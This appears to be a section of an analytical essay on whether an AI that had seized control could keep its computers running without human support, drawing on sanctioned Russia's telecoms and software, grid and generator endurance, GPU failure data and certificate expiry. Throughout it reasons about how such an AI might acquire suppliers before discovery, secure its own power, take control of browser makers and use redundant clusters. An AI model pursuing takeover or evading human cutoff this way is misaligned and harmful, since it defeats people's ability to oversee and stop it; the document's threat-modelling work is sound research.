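Russia's telecoms networks had not collapsed by March 2024. Kolomychenko (2024), in *The Impact and Limits of Sanctions on Russia's Telecoms Industry*, judged that they could keep working in their existing state for at least another decade. Operators had bought large stocks of equipment early in the war, and they also used gray imports, which reach a country through resellers without the manufacturer's consent. Kolomychenko used trade records to count 2,105 batches of Ericsson equipment and 1,298 of Nokia equipment that entered Russia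 in 2022. Some of it came through operators' sister companies abroad, which installed new equipment in their own networks and sent their used equipment to Russia because manufacturers generally no longer tracked it.

However, the industry faced higher prices and grew more slowly. New equipment could cost several times its list price after passing through a chain of intermediaries. Operators installed over 60% fewer new base stations and used most of their equipment to repair the networks they already had. Kolomychenko expected the stockpiles to run out by the end of 2024.

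The government still considered the old equipment useful in 2026. Interfax's *Telecoms operators from Russia's 'big four' will be able to use 'old'* (2026) describes a ministry proposal from August to let operators launch 5G service with foreign equipment they had installed before September. They would gradually switch to Russian 5G base stations between 2027 and the end of 2031. The ministry would hardly have planned a new service around this equipment if the loss of updates had made it unusable.

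Later measurements of speed or reliability would be hard to interpret because Russian authorities have repeatedly shut down mobile internet service since 2025, officially to hinder Ukrainian drones. The shutdowns lower average measurements of service, and a user can't easily tell a shutdown from an outage caused by old software.

So far the record fits the skeptics' expectation that worn and missing parts would hurt an operator, and gives less support to the industry sources' fear of missing software. But it is an imperfect test of running without updates. Huawei, the largest supplier in Russia in 2021, continued to update and maintain its equipment there, according to Mukherjee and Marrow's sources. Nokia applied for four export licenses to support its former customers and obtained one. A comparison of base stations that kept receiving updates with those that didn't would show the software's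 effect much more clearly, but nobody has published one.

### Foreign software still running

Many Russian companies also still use foreign business software. Tunik-Fryz's *No equivalent* describes a survey published in January 2026 by Naumen, a Russian IT company. More than 70% of the respondents' companies still used foreign products, including programs for managing customer records, projects and documents. When asked why, 32% of respondents said no Russian equivalent existed, 16% said the alternatives cost too much, and 12% said they were waiting for the foreign vendors to return.

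Naumen surveyed just over 80 managers. If they had been a random sample, the margin of error for a result of 70% would be about 10 percentage points either way:

1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 80) ≈ 0.10.

The true share could then easily be 60% or 80%. A survey of managers in selected industries may also be unrepresentative in ways this calculation doesn't cover.

The share was similar for backup software, which stores copies of an organization's data. The Moscow Times' *Russia Still Relies on Western Backup Software Despite Push for Domestic IT* reports that the Russian technology company K2Tech found about 70% of companies in key industries relying on foreign backup systems in March 2026. The American product Veeam alone accounted for 32% of usage. K2Tech's Mikhail Kostsov said that companies often kept foreign systems for their most critical work and tried Russian ones where a failure would matter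 less. If losing vendor support had made the foreign systems unreliable, companies would have had good reason to move their most critical work to Russian systems first.

Neither survey measured how much of this software had lost its vendor's support. Some companies may have bought products from foreign vendors that still served Russia, and others may have received updates through intermediaries. Meduza's *Still loading* reports that state-owned companies spent over 24 million rubles on Microsoft software in 2024, despite an order from President Putin to stop using Western software by January 2025. The surveys are therefore good evidence that the vendors' withdrawal didn't force companies to stop using foreign software, but weaker evidence that companies could use it for years without outside help.

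The surveys also included only companies that still existed, so they would have missed any that failed because their software stopped working. There is no sign that this happened often.

Replacing the software was slow. In a November 2024 presentation cited by Meduza, the head of a Russian center for replacing imported software listed 837 industrial processes that companies needed to move to Russian programs. No Russian program existed for 412 of them, or 49%. In a separate survey, 62% of companies had compatibility problems when they introduced new software. Yulia Denisenko, who runs a Russian software company, estimated that developers might need another 14 or 15 years to replace all the software essential to industry and government.

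An AI that had to replace all its vendors' software at once might do better than Russia's slow progress suggests. The list covers industries such as farming, car manufacturing and energy, so most of it would probably be irrelevant to keeping a cluster running. An AI might also write software much faster than Russian companies did. The slow replacement mattered less to those companies because their old programs usually kept working in the meantime.

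### Services that the provider could switch off

In early 2026, Russian forces in Ukraine lost the use of Starlink, a satellite internet service, when its American operator, SpaceX, blocked the terminals they were using. The terminals still worked, but a terminal is useful only while SpaceX's network accepts its connection, so physical possession and administrative control of the device didn't help.

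A Russian operator with a used Ericsson base station runs the network around it, so if Ericsson refuses to send new software, the operator can keep using the software already installed. SpaceX, by contrast, provided the satellite connection itself and could end it at once. An AI that controlled servers in several cities but relied on someone else's satellites to connect them could lose the connection in the same way while every server kept running.

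Some business software gives its vendor similar power. Meduza warns that Western developers could cut off Russian companies' access at any moment, which might stop production or destroy data. The risk is greatest for programs that need the vendor's servers.

A provider may also choose not to use its power. In 2022, Ukraine asked ICANN and RIPE, which allocates IP addresses in Europe and neighboring regions, to revoke Russia's country domains and IP addresses and cut off its access to the root servers of the domain name system. Both refused, according to EFF, so Russian websites kept their names and addresses even while losing their certificates. Cutting off a whole country would have hurt millions of people who had no part in the war, so a request to remove one AI's domains might get a different answer.

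### Where the comparison with an AI fails

Russia always had some suppliers. Let's Encrypt, Huawei and resellers in China, Hong Kong and Turkey continued to do business with at least some Russian organizations. Governments that disagreed about Ukraine might unite against an AI known to be trying to seize control of the world. Until it was discovered, though, the AI might find suppliers more easily than a sanctioned bank, because no public list would name it.

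Russia also had many skilled engineers. Justin Sherman (2025) reports in *Russia's Cyber Firms Are Getting Rich During War* that Positive Technologies, a sanctioned Russian security company, hired Cisco engineers when the American network equipment maker closed its Moscow office. Their experience stayed in Russia after Cisco left. An AI might replace much of that skill, but today's agents have done worst on unfamiliar server failures, where experienced staff are most useful.

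Russia solved other problems with money and the help of people who could legally own companies, sign contracts and move goods. One Hong Kong intermediary supplied Russia with over $200 million of electronics in 2022, according to Kolomychenko. An AI could trade this way only through human allies or a company it controlled.

The government's help would be harder for an AI to replace. Russia officially allowed imports without the manufacturer's consent. Ivan Kharin, the head of a Russian IT company, said that many companies kept using foreign software because they weren't punished for it. The government could also count on domestic browser makers to accept its root certificate, while an AI without a government behind it would have to persuade browser makers or take control of them before strangers' devices would accept its certificates.

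But much of Russia's trouble came from serving the public. A bank's website has to work on millions of customers' own phones, and a mobile operator has to cover remote villages. An AI maintaining only its own cluster would have neither problem.

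## Whether expiry dates would matter before power and hardware do

Russian companies had electricity and repair crews throughout, so a revoked certificate could be their most serious problem at the time. If everyone died, an AI would face the same kinds of expiry dates, but its computers might lose power first.

### The first four days

Una, an engineer who has spent months in power plant control rooms, estimated in *When the zombies take over, how long till the electricity fails* how long North American power plants would run if their operators suddenly disappeared. A coal plant typically holds 8 to 24 hours of fuel in its bunkers, and someone has to push more coal onto the conveyor with a bulldozer. An operator also has to respond to an alarm every one to three hours. Una expected many coal plants to shut down within 12 to 18 hours. Gas pipelines would keep their pressure for one to three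 days in most regions. Nuclear plants might last a few days to a week, and hydroelectric plants might last days or weeks.

The grid would fail sooner than its most reliable plants, because the loss of a few plants can bring down others. Una guessed that most of the United States and Canada would be without power within 24 hours. National Geographic also says that fossil-fuel plants would shut down within a day without a continuous fuel supply. When Una wrote, coal supplied about half of American electricity. Gas has since replaced much of that coal, but gas plants need working pipelines.

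People who argue about AI takeover disagree more widely about how long the power would last. The critic of the solar-panel scenario expected the grid to collapse within days. In another online discussion, one participant wrote that electrical infrastructure would last "quite a while", because solar panels would keep working indefinitely and nuclear and hydroelectric plants could run by themselves for weeks or months. An AI could also store energy beforehand, shut parts of the grid down in an orderly way, or run in a data center with its own nuclear plant. The participant's opponent had been thinking of days or weeks, but accepted that months was plausible.

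These estimates conflict less than they seem to, because they assume different amounts of preparation. Una also considered a slower disaster, in which operators had time to split the grid into islands and cut off areas that no longer needed power. Coal plants keep about 45 to 60 days of coal on site, which might last six months or more at reduced output. Nuclear plants could run for perhaps a year or more before refueling. An AI with access to the plants' controls could do some of this work, such as responding to alarms and disconnecting empty cities, but without robots it couldn't drive the bulldozer or replace a broken pump.

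Most data center operators have diesel generators for power failures, according to Uptime Institute's *Energy crisis elevates the importance of fuel management* (2026). TechTarget reports that the generator maker Cummins recommends at least 12 hours of fuel. *Diesel vs Gas Generator*, an unsigned comparison page, gives 24 to 72 hours or more. If the grid failed a day after the last person died, an unprepared data center would lose power between a day and a half and four days after that death. The AI could make the fuel last longer by switching off most of its servers.

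Few certificates would expire that soon. If 100 one-year certificates had expiry dates spread evenly through the year, about one would expire in those four days.

### Cooling and missed maintenance

An AI with its own power supply would still need cooling. Many new AI servers use liquid cooling. An NTT employee quoted in Data Center Dynamics' *How liquid cooling impacts uptime thinking* considers it more complicated than air cooling, with more ways to fail. Spare pumps usually take over when one breaks. If they don't, dense AI systems reach critical temperatures within seconds, according to Schneider Electric's *Liquid cooling failures in AI data centers* (2026). Introl's *Liquid Cooling vs Air* (2025) gives less than ten seconds at full load for systems that bring coolant directly to the chip. Schneider Electric sells cooling equipment and has an interest in stressing the danger, but an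 automatic shutdown would have to act before an operator could. The AI then couldn't use the machines until the pump was repaired.

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, Fulton (2020) reported in *Freeze Time* that experts expected a whole data center could go one month, perhaps two, without regular maintenance. Managers were planning for up to six months, and the chairman of an engineering consultancy expected "nightmares" if the disruption lasted much longer. The main worry was that operators would run out of spare parts and be unable to order more. An NTT executive warned that after six months without maintenance, his teams could face up to five times their normal workload.

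The pandemic didn't test this estimate properly, because staff still went into the buildings to do essential work and at least one large operator kept its ordinary maintenance schedule. An empty building would probably do worse than the experts expected, unless the AI reduced the load on its equipment.

### How long the hardware lasts

Estimates of how long GPUs last vary widely. Goedecke, in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, traced a popular claim of "three years at most" to an anonymous Google employee, quoted by an anonymous investor. He compared that claim with records from Titan, a supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019. Over 95% of its best-cooled GPUs survived three years. After six years, survival in that group ranged from just over 60% to above 90%, depending on position.

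Other researchers have drawn very different conclusions from the Titan records. *SSH-Net* (2026) counts 4,220 first failures among 19,319 GPUs, or about 22%, over nearly seven years. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, gives an average life of about 2.8 years and uses a failure rate of 0.3 a year. At that constant rate, 1 − e^(−0.3 × 7), or about 88%, of GPUs would fail within seven years. *GATE* may have averaged only the GPUs that failed, which would leave out the longest-lived ones. However, the 22% may be too low as a seven-year failure rate, because some GPUs were replacements that hadn't run for the whole period.

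Data from newer AI clusters looks worse at first. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites IBM's finding that 2 to 5% of the hardware in its AI clusters failed each month and that many failures required repairs by the vendor. If every failure removed a machine permanently, half would be gone after 14 months at the higher rate and 34 months at the lower one.

Many hardware failures don't need anyone to touch the machine. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) recorded 17 failures in 55 days on a cluster of 504 NVIDIA B200 GPUs. Ten produced NVIDIA error codes, and the recommended response to all ten was to restart a program, reset a GPU or reboot a server, which an administrator can normally do remotely. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) studied 1,168 GPUs over 855 days and found that each server was available 99.5% of the time. One memory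 error lasted 17 days because nobody monitored for it or reset the GPU. An AI that watched its machines closely could avoid that sort of loss, although it would still need replacements for GPUs that kept failing.

Meta's records also count some failures caused by firmware as hardware failures, which blurs the line between physical and non-physical upkeep. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, report 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers in a large training job. Solid-state drives caused 4.4% of them, or about 37 a year per 1,000 servers. A growing number of the drive failures came from a firmware bug that stopped drives from accepting new data. New firmware might have prevented these failures. Worn drives may also fail more often than their makers claim, according to older studies cited in *Adaptive Fault Injection Planning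 for Multi-Layer Self-Healing AI Infrastructure* (2026).

### What would stop first

The table assumes that people disappear and nobody renews or replaces anything. Certificate and license times run from the last renewal.

| Dependency | How long it might last | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Chips after a total cooling failure | Less than 10 seconds at full load | Introl |
| Grid power | About a day, or a year or more from a few prepared plants | Una |
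| Generator fuel | 12 to 72 hours or more | TechTarget; *Diesel vs Gas Generator* |
| Data center without regular maintenance | 1 to 2 months, perhaps 6 | Fulton |
| Dated software licenses | 60 days to 1 year | NVIDIA |
| Public certificates | Up to 200 days | CA/Browser Forum |
| Internal certificates | 1 year by default, or 10 for the authority | Kubernetes |
| Half of the GPU servers | 14 months to more than 6 years | *ReviveMoE*; Goedecke |
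| Disks | Trouble on about 4% of servers a year, or sudden failure after 3 years and 9 months with HPE's flaw | Salpekar and colleagues; NCSC Ireland |

Expiry dates would hardly matter for an AI that relied on the ordinary grid and hadn't prepared, because it would run out of power weeks or months before most of its certificates and licenses expired.

The order changes if the AI has secured its own electricity, for instance from solar panels and batteries. Licenses and certificates would then start expiring around when missed maintenance began to cause trouble, and well before most GPUs failed. Non-physical upkeep would add most to the skeptic's case if the AI could keep its machines powered, cooled and repaired but couldn't renew a certificate. That combination would be strange unless the AI lacked a key or someone else's recognition.

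If people were alive and had decided to refuse service to the AI, they could also disconnect its electricity. A utility could do that faster than a certificate could expire.

### One overlooked item among a hundred

A skeptic might reply that the AI only has to overlook one thing to fail. Suppose it has 100 upkeep items and handles each one independently with probability p. The chance that it handles them all is p^100, which is about 37% if p = 0.99 and about 90% if p = 0.999. To have a 99% chance of handling them all, the AI could miss only about one item in 10,000.

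Independence is a poor assumption, though, because an AI that can renew one kind of certificate can probably renew another. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the AI is well suited to upkeep and handles each item with probability 0.999, and a 10% chance that it is poorly suited and handles each with probability 0.909. The average is still 0.99, but the chance of handling all 100 items rises from 37% under independence to 81%. The danger lies mostly in the poorly suited case, where the AI would miss about nine items.

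A second attempt could help even more. If the AI noticed every miss in time and had an independent 99% chance of correcting it, the chance of handling all 100 items would rise to 99%. But some mistakes would defeat the second attempt as well. If half of them did, the chance would be only about 60%. Some faults can persist through many attempts. When Lablup's software automatically restarted interrupted training jobs, it made 73 attempts in 12 cases and succeeded in 4 of those cases. That was still a better success rate than people achieved by restarting jobs themselves.

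An AI could retry a failed renewal many times before a known expiry date, but it would have no warning of an unknown firmware fault like the one in HPE's drives.

The AI could also run in several places. If it had five clusters, each with an independent 37% chance of avoiding every mistake, there would be a 90% chance that at least one would avoid them all. Five identical clusters would provide much less protection, since they would probably share a forgotten certificate.

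Operators of large AI systems already face the same arithmetic with hardware, and they cannot prevent every failure. *MCCL* (2026) cites an estimate for a cluster of 100,000 GPUs in which each network link lasts five years on average. Five years is about 43,800 hours, so with 100,000 links the first failure would come after about 26 minutes.

Instead, operators limit how much work each failure interrupts. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that a training job on 100,000 GPUs would fail every 18 minutes and take 10 minutes to restart, leaving only 44% of the time for useful work. They divided the job into groups, so that a failure stopped one group while the others continued. This cut the delay to three minutes and raised useful time to 80%. An AI running as many separate copies would be affected even less, because a failed server would stop only the copies that used it. Dividing the work would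 also limit the effect of expired certificates if they expired at different times, but not if every cluster relied on one root certificate.

### Practicing with the clock set forward

The AI would find many of these overlooked items by setting the clock forward on a spare cluster. It would learn more by moving the clock a week at a time than by jumping ten years at once, because a single jump would make every certificate expire before the renewal programs could run. Ten years would take about 520 steps, or less than four days at ten minutes a step.

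If the copy was much smaller than the real cluster, it might behave differently. Lablup describes a storage problem that appeared when 60 servers worked together but not in tests with two to four. Five organizations had to share their monitoring data to find the cause. The problem came from heavy traffic, so it is weak evidence about expiry dates. It does suggest that a small copy wouldn't reveal every way a large cluster could fail, such as thousands of machines requesting new certificates at once.

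Companies also cause failures on purpose to test their systems. Salpekar and colleagues introduced about 1,500 faults into dozens of training jobs, each with hundreds of GPUs, to check a tool that finds the faulty server. The tool identified the right one in 97.8% of cases.

Physical upkeep is much harder to practice. Nobody can set a clock forward to see how a GPU will wear, and the Titan records took nearly seven years to collect. A data center can disconnect itself from the grid for an hour to test its generators, but that doesn't show whether an AI could keep a power plant supplied with fuel for a year. To practice making chips, an AI would need a chip factory. AI Impacts' claim that people would notice the tests is therefore more convincing for power and chips than for software, where such tests are ordinary work.

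### Whether physical ability includes the rest

An AI that could maintain power plants, cooling systems and chip factories could probably do non-physical upkeep too, because all that machinery contains computers. Robots need drivers, pump controllers run firmware, and factory machines have to authenticate to each other. An AI couldn't keep the equipment running for years without also maintaining its software.

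*The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), by the research organization Epoch AI, offers a useful way to reason about such claims. Epoch AI complains that people have thought hard about how capable AI might become but have rarely estimated how hard particular technologies would be for it to build. It suggests starting with AIs about as good as the best human experts. If a billion of them could develop a technology within a few years, a billion smarter ones surely could too.

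This reasoning is easier to apply to upkeep than to futuristic technology, because human administrators already renew certificates and repair drivers every day. AIs that matched those administrators could do the same work with the same access. But no one has run the whole chip industry without its existing workers.

Epoch AI acknowledges that an AI's abilities might be uneven. An AI might control robots well but lose track of a certificate that it had to replace once in ten years. But AI agents can already do some server repairs, while robots are still far from being able to staff a power plant. If this pattern continues, AI will gain the non-physical skills first.

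The argument fails for signing keys and recognition by other parties, because skill doesn't give an AI either one. An AI that could also do physical work could lack even more keys, since its robots and pumps might also run only signed firmware.

Cui and colleagues found that the GPU System Processor was the least reliable hardware component in the kind of NVIDIA GPUs that such an AI might inherit. This processor runs the signed firmware that Nouveau now uses. Over 99% of its errors left the GPU unusable until someone rebooted the server. In one case the server was unavailable for 23 hours, though much of that time was probably spent waiting for other jobs to finish. An AI could reboot the server each time, but it couldn't install its own improved firmware.

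An AI with power and robots but no chip factory would have to live with such faults for as long as it used inherited GPUs. If those GPUs lasted many years, it would have more time to build a factory, but undiscovered firmware faults would also have more time to appear.
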